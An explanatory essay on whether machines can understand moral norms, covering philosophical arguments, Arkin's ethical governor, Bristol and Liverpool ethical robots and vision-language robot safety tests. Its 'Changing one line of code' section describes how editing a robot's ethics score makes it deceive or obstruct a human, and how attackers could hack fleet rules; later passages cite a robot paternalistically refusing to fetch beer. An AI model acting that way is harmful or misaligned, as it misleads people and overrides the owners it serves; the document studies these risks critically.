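In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) extends the worry to moral decisions in general. Semler argues that delegating them to present AI systems is wrong even if the outputs are reliable and accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. On this view, if a care home let a robot decide which resident to help first, the choice would not be a moral action even if the robot always got the order right. But few people would object if software decided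 which corridor to clean first, and it is difficult to say which events ought to be moral actions.

### Consciousness and "moral zombies"

A being has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that being, for instance if pain hurts it. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. In 2021 Carissa Véliz described algorithms as "moral zombies". The argument can be set out like this:

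1. A moral agent must be able to understand and respond to moral reasons, such as the fact that an action would hurt someone.
2. Nobody can do this without some sense of what pleasure and pain are, which requires feeling.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

For Véliz, a moral agent needs only a basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain, and need not have felt every kind of pain. She argues that when people consider an action, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this motivates them to act one way or another.

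Semler disputes the claim that feeling is necessary. Semler identifies four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that each could exist without consciousness.

The first capacity is action. Drivers often brake without being aware of every press of the pedal. The usual theories explain intentional action by beliefs, desires and intentions, which need not involve any feeling. For example, a traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief does not feel like anything.

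A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can still have the concept of it, and a being that had never felt pain could likewise know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects by comparing pain to colour. A blind person with a device that identified light frequencies could draw most of the inferences sighted people draw about red, but would not fully grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler answers that the blind person could learn about those connections, and that it is implausible to say she has no concept of red at all.

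Responsiveness to moral reasons has several parts, which Semler illustrates with Aleks, a man choosing a way home. Aleks has to notice that the quick path would injure a bystander, treat this as counting against that path, and be able to change his route because of it. People often feel emotion when they decide this way, but they can also reason coldly, and sometimes have to act against their strongest feelings.

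Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also conclude that the action is wrong when given the reason, supply the reason when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Semler thinks none of these abilities requires feeling. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, for example, even though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

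Véliz's supporters can point out that everyone in these examples feels something. A man who has never been a refugee has at least been frightened. Semler admits this, and also that the case for understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative because no such being exists. But Semler thinks Véliz's side has to explain why a small core of feeling is indispensable. One possible explanation is that a being with no feelings could learn that pain is bad only in the way it might learn that a chess position is bad, by studying how others respond to it. The two sides disagree about whether that would be enough. Imagining a zombie that reasons exactly as a human does will not resolve this, because Véliz would deny that its reasoning amounted to understanding.

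Semler also concedes that the argument will not persuade people who think emotions are central to moral responsibility. P. F. Strawson, for instance, explained responsibility through attitudes such as resentment.

Even if Semler is right about what is possible, machines may still be far from it. In the thesis, completed in January 2025, Semler found that large language models and systems trained by trial and error had no mental states and only minimal moral competence. Semler used two approaches. The first considers whether beliefs and desires are the best way to make sense of a system's behaviour, and the second looks for suitable representations inside it. Models have improved a great deal since then. More consistent behaviour could change the result of the first approach, but not, by itself, that of the second.

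A critic who objects that a robot isn't conscious therefore also has to say which ability it lacks as a result, or why the particular job needs someone who can feel. A hospice might have good reasons to want a person at a deathbed even if a robot could make all the same decisions.

### Giving and being asked for reasons

Some philosophers think that responsibility depends more on relations between people than on what happens inside any one of them. Stephen Darwall argues that moral obligations come from demands that people have the authority to make on one another. A patient who tells a nurse to let go of her wrist is claiming a right to be released, as well as reporting that it hurts. Robert Brandom gives a similar account of language, in which anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment that they must defend if others challenge it.

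Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, applies both ideas to machines:

1. To be responsible under a norm is to be answerable to others, which includes recognising their right to demand reasons.
2. Machines cannot recognise anyone's right to demand reasons, and they cannot take on commitments.
3. Therefore, machines cannot be responsible agents, and humans must keep the final authority over decisions about life and death.

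Battaglia adds that an agent must own the process behind its decisions, a condition from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. In Battaglia's view, a machine with ethical rules has only a "simulated morality".

Hooker's *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) gives a much less demanding account. For Hooker, something is an agent if people can reasonably explain its behaviour by reasons it gives, as well as mechanically. A mosquito is not an agent because nobody can reasonably suppose that it thought about whom to bite. Hooker imagines a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, the robot says that its mechanic found rust in its joints at a check-up and told it to stay away from water until it has a protective coating. If the owner can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, Hooker thinks it is rational to regard it as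 an agent, whether or not it has feelings and even if the owner knows its program thoroughly. Hooker accepts the surprising consequence that the owner could not then throw the robot away just because he wanted a new one.

Engineers can test part of the robot's explanation by changing the reading from its rust sensor and seeing whether it then washes the dishes. If it still leaves them, rust was probably not the reason. A robot that passed many such tests would have a good claim to be an agent by Hooker's standard. It would not yet satisfy Battaglia, who would also want it to recognise that the owner is entitled to an answer and to treat its answer as a commitment. A robot that gave rust as its reason on Monday and then washed the car on Tuesday would not be treating its answer as a commitment.

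The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that machines could take at least some part in these exchanges. The essay argues that because military robots are certain to make mistakes, their designers should want them to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot might, for example, stop and check its other targets when a medic shouts that it has just fired on an ambulance. That would be useful, but Battaglia could still say that the robot had processed the shout as one more input without accepting the blame.

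Punishment is harder to reproduce. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Sifakis (2026) points out that switching a machine off or restricting its work does not affect it as prison affects a person. Even if its software penalized killing extremely heavily, the machine would not suffer the consequences as a human would.

Battaglia says that machines lack these capacities however advanced they become, but supports this mostly by describing what AI systems do now. Making responsibility depend on mutual recognition is also a problem, because people might one day decide to recognise some machines. Battaglia would then need a further argument to show that they were mistaken.

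Someone can also understand a norm without being fully responsible for breaking it. A ten-year-old, for example, may understand very well why it is wrong to hit her brother before anyone holds her fully responsible for doing so. Semler draws a related distinction between agents whose actions can be morally wrong and agents who can also be responsible for them. Battaglia's argument therefore supports keeping humans answerable for what machines do more strongly than it supports the claim that a machine could never understand a norm.

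### What a body adds

People learn many norms through their bodies, for instance by being hurt, by waiting in queues and by sharing food. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that something similar would bring intelligent machines close to human morality:

1. A machine with intelligence as general as a human's will need a body that interacts closely with its surroundings.
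2. Beings with bodies live in a world where resources are finite, where they do best by cooperating, and where tools and culture shape what they do.
3. Human morality grows out of these conditions.
4. Therefore, a machine with fully general intelligence will share the foundations of human morality.

Cruz is answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as counting grains of sand. Cruz thinks this treats intelligence as independent of bodies and places. The paper draws on embodied cognition, a research programme that studies how thinking involves the body and its environment as well as the brain. For example, leeches swam effectively with normal feedback from the water, but in one experimental preparation that removed this contact, a leech's nerve cells did not fire fast enough to produce swimming.

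Cruz acknowledges that the evidence for this research programme is uneven. In one well-known experiment, people reportedly found cartoons funnier when they held a pen in their teeth, which forced their faces into a smile. Later researchers could not reproduce the result.

The claim that general intelligence needs a body is also open to doubt. Sifakis sees every reason to believe that an AI agent, which would not need a body, could pass the final examinations in medicine as well as students do. Cruz could reply that passing examinations is a narrow ability. But Cruz also says that an intelligence too far from human concerns would not seem like intelligence to us, which comes close to making the claim about bodies true by definition.

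The shared conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. When two agents need the same resource, Cruz lists dividing it, conflict and deception among the possible outcomes. Living with limited resources forces an agent to take others into account, but it can do so for bad ends, as a burglar does when he waits for the householder to go out. Cruz accepts this, and claims only that machines' values would vary about as much as people's do.

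The argument also leaves out most of the machines a reviewer will encounter. Cruz explicitly excludes special-purpose devices, and a loitering munition is clearly one. A driverless taxi has a body and shares the road, but it was not born into a culture and needs only room to pass from other drivers. Installing a language model in a robot does not automatically give it the social life that matters to Cruz.

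A body can still help a robot with some concepts, such as gentleness. Gentleness depends on force, speed and how the other person reacts, and a robot can measure all three while it helps someone out of a chair. If it grips a wrist at 40 newtons and the patient pulls away, it learns something about this patient that it could not have learned from any text. It has still not felt a grip that was too tight, though Semler would say that it may not need to.

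### Knowing a rule and being unable to break it

Engineers can make a machine obey a norm without giving it any representation of the norm. Three hypothetical driverless taxis come to a red light. The first has no rule about red lights in its software and drives through. The second has the rule but also drives through, because its passenger is having a heart attack and its planner gives more weight to reaching the hospital. The third tries to drive through, but a separate safety device locks its brakes.

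A camera at the junction would record that two taxis broke the rule and one stopped. It would not show that the taxi that stopped may have no information about the rule, or that one that drove through took it into account. Sifakis uses this distinction to separate norms from physical constraints. A concrete barrier makes driving on impossible, whereas a red light forbids it but leaves it possible. Blocking a forbidden action with an external mechanism does not show that the machine recognised the prohibition. If the mechanism breaks, that is a technical failure and not necessarily an ethical decision by the machine.

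Sifakis expresses the difference in logical notation. Let does(x, a) mean that agent x performs action a, let may(x, a) mean that the norms stored in the agent's memory permit the action, and let knows(x, p) mean that the agent's memory contains the statement p. The symbol ∧ stands for "and", and ¬ for "not". An agent that knowingly breaks a norm satisfies

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)).

An agent that does something forbidden without having the prohibition in its memory satisfies

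does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬may(x, a)).

The taxi with the heart patient fits the first formula, and the taxi with no rule fits the second. Lying has a similar form. An agent is dishonest if it says p while its memory contains ¬p. In each case, someone has to look inside the machine to find out which description is true.

In these formulas, "knows" requires only a stored statement, which could be false. A car might store "stop at red" without any information about why people should stop. The formulas therefore distinguish ignorance from disobedience, but they do not show whether a machine understands a norm. They are also difficult to apply to a neural network, which may have no list of norms for an engineer to read. Sifakis recommends designing machines with an explicit memory of their goals, norms and values, partly so that people can inspect it.

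The taxi with the locked brakes may be the safest of the three. To be certain that a surgical robot never cuts beyond a marked line, a designer should probably install a physical stop, whatever the robot understands. The maker can cite the stop as evidence of safety but should not present it as evidence of moral reasoning.

### Evidence of understanding

A reviewer assessing a claim that a machine understands a norm should decide which of these arguments to accept before looking at the results, because each argument makes different evidence relevant.

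| Concern | Evidence of understanding | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Codifiability | Sound verdicts in new cases that no written rule covers | High scores on cases like those in the rulebook or training data |
| Right reasons | Decisions that change when the morally relevant fact changes | The right outcome |
| Consciousness, for Véliz | Signs that the machine can feel | Fluent talk about pain |
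| Consciousness, for Semler | The four capacities, with or without feeling | A humanlike face or voice |
| Answerability | Accepting a legitimate demand and keeping to commitments | An explanation on request |
| Embodiment | Taking part in a shared social life and picking up its norms | Having sensors and motors |

An examiner could test a robot for the abilities Hills describes. One norm for a care robot might be that nobody should pull a frail patient up by the arm. A nurse tells the robot that pulling could dislocate the patient's shoulder, and the examiner checks whether the robot can follow this explanation and put it in different words. The examiner then mentions that another patient has a fragile hip, and checks whether the robot draws a sensible conclusion about turning him over in bed. Finally, the examiner says that it was wrong to drag a third patient by the ankle, and asks the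 robot why.

A robot might pass by repeating things from its training text. Its speech and its movements may also come from different software, so it could explain the danger perfectly and then pull on the arm. The examiner should therefore also watch it lift a weighted dummy. The examination could also fail a robot that does understand, just as some excellent nurses would do badly in it. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Semler discusses, warns against confusing moral understanding with the ability to put it into words.

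Even when a machine's words and movements agree, its behaviour may not be enough to show that it understands. Sifakis gives the example of an AI system that passes the ordinary driving test. Examiners can license a human after a short test because they assume that the person already has a model of the world, understands traffic rules, notices what other drivers intend and can make ethical judgements in unexpected situations. They cannot assume any of this about the machine, so they learn less when it passes. They cannot even assume that a system that handles a difficult junction will handle an easier one, since driving systems have sometimes failed to do so in simulation.

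Part of the remedy is to test the machine on pairs of situations. In some pairs, only a morally irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and the machine's decision should stay the same. In others, only the morally relevant fact changes, such as whether a patient says "stop" or "don't stop", and the decision should change too. Engineers can also alter a fact or norm stored in the machine and check whether its behaviour changes as its explanation implies.

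These tests provide evidence about the capacities Semler describes and about whether a moral fact influenced a decision. They would not satisfy Véliz, because a machine could pass all of them without feeling anything, and there is no agreed test for feeling in a machine. The tests also require access to the machine's records and settings. If the maker refuses that access, a reviewer can report how well the machine follows its norms in the situations tested, but has little basis for saying it understands them.

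## Programming moral rules into a robot

Rules that engineers wrote by hand are much easier for a reviewer to read than what a neural network has learned. Between about 2009 and 2016, research groups in Atlanta, Bristol and Liverpool built robots and simulated aircraft with their moral rules in a separate piece of software. Engineers still build on these designs. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), for example, extends the work of all three groups.

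Hand-written rules still face the codifiability objection, which holds that morality cannot be fully captured in rules. A reviewer therefore needs to know who chose the rules, what the machine does when they conflict, and how anyone would notice a failure.

### A filter between the planner and the weapon

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an "ethical governor" for armed robots and tested it in a simulator. The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within set limits. When the robot's ordinary control software issues a command to attack, the governor either passes it on to the weapon or blocks it.

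The governor works from two lists of constraints. Forbidding constraints come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a commander's instructions on when troops may fire. Obligating constraints come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a description in plain language and a logical form that software can check. The one protecting cultural property, for instance, forbids an attack if

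TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark,

which means that the robot has identified an enemy target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

Before the governor considers an attack, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. Let λ be the system's certainty about what the target is, and τ the minimum certainty for the mission. The governor then permits fire only if

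- λ ≥ τ,
- every forbidding constraint is false,
- at least one obligating constraint is true, and
- it can find a weapon and a release point that keep collateral damage acceptable.

For the last condition, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards points that would break a forbidding constraint and keeps the one with the least expected death and destruction. It then compares this damage with the target's military importance, which is rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. If the damage is too great, the governor moves on to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

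In one test, a simulated drone with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs found an enemy convoy in a zone where it was allowed to attack. A hospital stood just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone had identified the convoy with enough certainty, no constraint forbade an attack, and the rules of engagement required attacking enemy convoys. The governor therefore began its damage calculation with a bomb. It rejected release points where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartments, and found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy's importance was level 2, so the governor accepted this as low damage and allowed the drone to drop the bomb.

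In another test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

The taxi example shows that the order in which the governor considers weapons is a moral choice. It considers a weaker weapon only if the stronger one would do too much damage. In the researchers' invented figures, a bomb could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away and a Hellfire missile only up to 20 feet away, so a missile might well have spared the taxi. The missile was also far less effective against a convoy, at 20% compared with 90% for the bomb. A conscientious officer might still have wanted to consider it, but the search stopped before reaching it. By choosing the search order, a programmer had in effect decided how much risk to civilians to accept for a better chance of destroying the convoy.

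In real use, lawyers and commanders would presumably supply the constraints. The design requires "two-key" permission for any change to the stored laws of war. When constraints conflict, a prohibition always overrides an obligation.

The governor may give no warning when it wrongly permits an attack, whereas a wrongly blocked attack is easy to notice because the governor reports which constraint blocked it. If the map omits a hospital, for example, the constraint protecting hospitals is never triggered, and the governor permits the strike. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption of the research, so the governor does not solve the problem of distinction.

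Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense planned to use the design, because researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback". He told Robohub, a robotics website, that his group had also developed a version for health care.

### A robot that simulates its next move

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, the Bristol group of Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a "consequence engine", a simulator of itself and its surroundings that predicts what each action would lead to. In their example, a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each move the robot could make and scores the danger to both of them, with 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

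| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. In this case, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human.

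The team tested the idea with small wheeled robots. One acted as the rescuer and others stood in for humans. The hole existed only in software, and the "humans" could not detect it. They did steer away from obstacles, so the rescuer could save one by getting in its way. Every half second the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. The engine ran on a laptop, and an external camera system tracked the robots, so the trials tested the decision procedure and not the robot's own ability to recognise danger.

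With one "human" in danger, the rescuer succeeded in every run. The team then sent two towards the hole from equal distances. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) gave the results of 33 runs:

- the robot saved one "human" in 16 runs,
- it saved both in 3, and
- it saved neither in 14.

The robot therefore saved nobody in 42% of the runs, although Winfield thought there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed it setting off towards one "human", turning towards the other almost immediately, and reaching neither in time. The engine started afresh every half second, so nothing committed the robot to a rescue it had begun. When it did save someone, this was largely because small differences in starting time and position had broken the tie.

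Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing which of the two "humans" to save, but decided against it because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That was reasonable for an experiment, but leaving such a rule out of a product is also a decision. In 14 of the experiment's runs, both "humans" fell into the hole. A robot that chose one at random and kept to that choice would probably have saved more of them without treating either as more valuable.

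The engineers also made moral choices when they set the scores. If they had given a collision 10 points, every move would have looked equally bad for the woman, and the robot would have kept itself safe and let her fall. The working robots used a more complicated calculation than the table. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as a weighted sum of how close the humans are to danger, how close the robot is to danger, and how close the robot is to its goal. With badly chosen weights, progress towards the goal could outweigh danger to someone's life.

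A mistaken prediction may be harder to detect than dithering, which is easy to see on video. The engine assumed that the other robots would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. A real pedestrian might have seen the hole and been about to stop. The robot would then knock into her unnecessarily, and its log would still record a successful rescue.

### Ranked principles and what a proof covers

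Experiments cover only the situations someone sets up. Louise Dennis and her colleagues in Liverpool wanted proof that a machine would follow its ethical rules in every situation its software could represent. They worked with a BDI agent, a program that stores its information (which may be false) as "beliefs", its aims as "desires" and its current commitments as "intentions".

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this to an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows the rules of the air. If its ordinary plans fail, a separate planner generates new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

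The agent compares plans from the most serious rank downwards. Let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates. Plan p is more ethical than plan q if there is some rank k for which

nₖ(p) < nₖ(q), and nⱼ(p) = nⱼ(q) for every rank j above k.

In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right.

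| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), a person (3) |
| Straight on | A manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left because the worst violation on that route has rank 2. No number of less serious violations can outweigh a more serious one. The agent also ignores the degree of harm. It would treat a route that endangers one person and a route that endangers fifty as equally bad, because each violates "do not collide with people" once.

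The team checked the agent with a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of another program for one that breaks a stated property. They used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the agent's attempts to avoid it. They proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. The checker explored 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property.

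The proof is about what the agent has stored in memory. In a later article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) say that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Suppose the aircraft's cameras miss the member of staff on the runway. The planner then labels the right turn with rank 1 only, which makes it better than the left turn. The agent turns right and hits him, and the proof is still valid. The proof also relies on the planner's labels, which the researchers wrote by hand for each scenario, and on the agent always being in exactly one context that its designers had foreseen.

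The proof also takes the ranking as given. In the paper's printed code for the brake failure, the four ranks appear in reverse order, probably by mistake. With those ranks, the paper's rule for comparing plans would send the aircraft straight towards the manned one. A model checker would catch the mistake if someone had written the property from the correct list, but not if they had copied it from the code. A reviewer should therefore ask who wrote the property and what they based it on.

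Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine's rescue experiment on a five-by-five grid, because a model checker needs a limited number of states. They proved that the engine never selected an action that would leave a human in the hole unless every other action would do the same. They also proved that the robot always reached its goal. But they could not prove that the humans always stayed out of the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach.

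A further calculation of the exact probabilities showed that human 1 never fell in, while human 2 fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot always moved first to the far corner of the grid, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and from there it could not reach human 2 in time. Each choice was correct by the engine's rules, but the engine looked only one action ahead, so it could not account for a harmless move leaving it with only bad options later.

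Engineers still use the method. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same kind of agent, partly because the model checker examines the actual code the robot will run, and does so in advance, so it doesn't slow the robot down. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development instead of only to its choice between plans. *Mechanical Conscience* addresses the short horizon by judging whole courses of behaviour. Its method keeps a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of how far a machine has departed from acceptable conduct. Such a total could reveal that a care robot hurries its patient slightly every morning, even if no single morning would trigger an alarm.

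### Learned virtues and the cost of computing

Some designers would rather have a robot learn good conduct than follow a list of rules. Stenseke's doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots* (2025) proposes a design that borrows from virtue ethics, the tradition that judges people by their character. The designer starts from the machine's job, works out which dispositions someone would need to do it well, and has the machine develop them through experience. For example, a robot in elderly care might need patience, and would learn from feedback what patience requires when helping someone bathe.

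In such a design, people don't write the rules, but they do choose the examples and decide what counts as success. Training settles conflicts between values implicitly, so a reviewer cannot look up which value takes priority. The robot can also fail in odd ways. Stenseke imagines one that tries to learn courage by watching people and copies a group of thrill-seekers. When a building catches fire, it rushes in without proper equipment and gets in the firefighters' way. Learned behaviour is also harder to prove correct. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) says that formal verification of purely learned ethics may be beyond current capabilities, so developers may have to rely on testing.

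*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) combines explicit reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If designers put morality into the rewards, the system treats right and wrong purely as a matter of consequences. The paper instead adds a reasoning unit that infers the agent's moral obligations, and further components meant to guarantee that the agent complies with them. A reviewer could then read the agent's moral reasoning, although the guarantee is only as good as the obligations the unit infers.

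Stenseke also studied how much computation moral theories require. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and intractable if the number grows faster, for instance as 2ⁿ. For n = 50, n² is 2,500, while 2ⁿ is about a quadrillion.

Stenseke found that nearly all the problems that the main moral theories pose are intractable unless something narrows them down. A machine that judges actions by their consequences has to plan and to work out causes and effects, often with incomplete information and among other agents with plans of their own. Each of these tasks is intractable in general. For example, the Bristol robot's engine could simulate 30 moves in half a second. Examining every sequence of three moves would take about 28,000 simulations and nearly eight minutes, and the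 "humans" would have fallen into the hole long before it finished.

Stenseke argues that moral rules are less simple to use than they seem. A rule such as "do not hit people" takes no time to look up, but the machine still has to establish whether it applies, and the rule is good only if somebody has already done the difficult work of justifying it. Learning shifts the work to training, where the machine needs enough good examples and its designers have to make assumptions about the task. No learning method does well on every possible task from a fixed number of examples.

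These results leave open whether machines can make moral decisions. They describe what a problem demands in general, but engineers can often find good enough answers in typical cases. Stenseke thinks that the same limits probably apply to human brains, and that a moral theory should not require decisions an agent lacks the resources to make. The results mainly give reviewers a reason to distrust any claim that a robot "weighs all the consequences". Its designers must have left some out, and they should be able to say which.

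### Changing one line of code

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots, one standing in for a human. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant robot knew the answer, and could do nothing, walk to either button itself, or point to either one. The "human" always went to the button it pointed to.

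The assistant predicted where both of them would end up after each action. It then scored the result for each player with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the player's final distance from the wrong button. A player standing on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and a player a metre away gets almost 1. The assistant chose the action with the highest total score, and the researchers changed only the line of code that set this total:

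- **Ethical:** total = the human's score. The assistant pointed to the correct button whenever the "human" headed for the wrong one.
- **Competitive:** total = the robot's own score. The assistant went to the correct button itself, even if it blocked the "human" by doing so.
- **Aggressive:** total = minus the human's score. The assistant pointed to the wrong button when the "human" was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing.

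Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising" but take its implications seriously. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtler versions of the same change. An owner or technician could choose bad settings, by accident or on purpose. They worry most that someone might hack the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Makers could encrypt the rules, or have each robot check them against a secure server and run without them if the check failed. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that this would stop a determined attacker, and they seriously question whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

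The argument against giving robots ethical rules is strongest when a robot's good behaviour depends on a few values in one accessible place. Keeping them there also makes the rules easy for a reviewer to inspect, so designers face a trade-off. But leaving the rules out would not remove all the danger. To avoid hitting pedestrians, a driverless car has to predict where they will go, and an attacker could misuse those predictions whether or not the car had an ethics module. Physical limits on speed and force would help in either case, because nobody can change them by editing code.

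### Whether anyone should build them

The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins have criticised the project of building artificial moral agents, machines with some capacity for moral reasoning. Stenseke sets out their replies to the usual reasons for building such machines.

One reason for programming moral rules into robots is that the robots would prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers could prevent as much harm by making machines safe. The Bristol experiment partly supports them, since a fence around the hole would have saved both "humans" in all 33 runs. But no one can fence off every hazard, and a robot that protected only itself and never bumped into anyone would have let the woman fall. If "safety" includes deciding when to bump into someone for her own good, a safe machine needs much the same rule as an ethical one, and the disagreement is partly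 about terminology.

Supporters also hope that moral machines would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that such refusals reduce people's freedom to overrule a mistaken machine. A car that will not start for a drunk driver usually prevents harm, but it could trap someone trying to escape an attacker.

Some supporters go further and suggest that machines could become morally better than people. That assumes standards for ranking moral ability exist and that we can know them, which many philosophers dispute. If a machine output a moral truth that no human could discover, people would have to take it on trust. The philosopher Shannon Vallor adds that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may get worse at making those decisions.

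The last reason is that building moral machines would teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, so a machine that implements a theory reveals little about people.

Stenseke accepts much of this but argues that the criticism applies mainly to machines that implement an ethical theory and ignore everything else that human morality depends on, and that designers can do better. Stenseke also argues that it is difficult to judge whether moral machines are desirable before anyone knows what kinds are possible. The dithering robot is a good example, because it exposed a missing rule that nobody would have found by debating whether robots can be moral. This second argument justifies laboratory experiments much more than it justifies selling the results, and Stenseke allows that some inventions are too dangerous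 to develop just to find out what is possible.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are most persuasive about machines whose moral choices people could avoid by redesigning the task, and less persuasive about a robot that has to act on someone's instructions all day. Stenseke mentions a robot servant that refuses to fetch another beer because beer is bad for its owner's health. Many people would find that intolerable. But a robot that always fetches the beer also follows a rule, and its maker should be able to explain why that rule is right for an owner who is recovering from alcoholism.

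## Testing robots run by vision-language models

The research robots in Atlanta, Bristol and Liverpool stored their moral rules in a form an engineer could read. Many newer robots have no readable list of rules, because they use a vision-language model (a neural network trained on text and images together) to choose their next action. A reviewer has to find out how norms got into the model and then test what the robot does.

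Engineers connect a vision-language model to a robot in two ways. They can use it as an agent, which receives camera images and an instruction and then calls ready-made motion commands such as "pick up the object at this point". Or they can retrain it as a vision-language-action model, which outputs the arm's movements directly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest system, which combines the two. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people and plans the steps, and a vision-language-action model carries them out. The planner can refuse a task in words, but an action model that outputs only movements can decline only by staying still.

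### How norms enter the model

A model learns its first norms from the text and images it trains on. Nobody has to write a rule against handing knives to babies, because much of what people write already reflects that norm. A robot model usually inherits these norms from a general-purpose one. According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extra training data on physical tasks. It complies with Google's content policies about as well as Flash does, but those policies restrict what a model may write or show, such as hate speech, and have little bearing on physical actions, such as where a robot should put a hot pan.

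Developers can add norms by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how Google fine-tuned an earlier planner on questions about whether actions were safe. Fine-tuning can also leave inherited norms with no effect on behaviour. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that vision-language-action models learn by imitating demonstrations of tasks, so this training doesn't teach them to decline a command they can carry out.

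The last route is to give the model written instructions with each request. Developers can do this with a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* presents a method for drafting constitutions automatically from real-world data. People can read and change these constitutions, as they could with hand-written constraints. But Arkin's governor used logic to check its constraints before every shot, whereas a constitution works only if the model applies it correctly to the scene in front of the robot.

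### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of safety questions drawn from real scenes and hospital injury reports. It covers 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. With the best generated constitution, a model reached an "alignment rate" of 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or none.

*Gemini Robotics* defines alignment as the share of yes-or-no verdicts that match people's judgements of safety. The model scored 84.3%, so it disagreed with people on about one question in six. The score does not show whether the model mistook dangerous actions for safe ones or the reverse. The score also depends on the mix of questions. In a home where one instruction in a hundred is dangerous, a model that always answered "safe" would be right 99% of the time.

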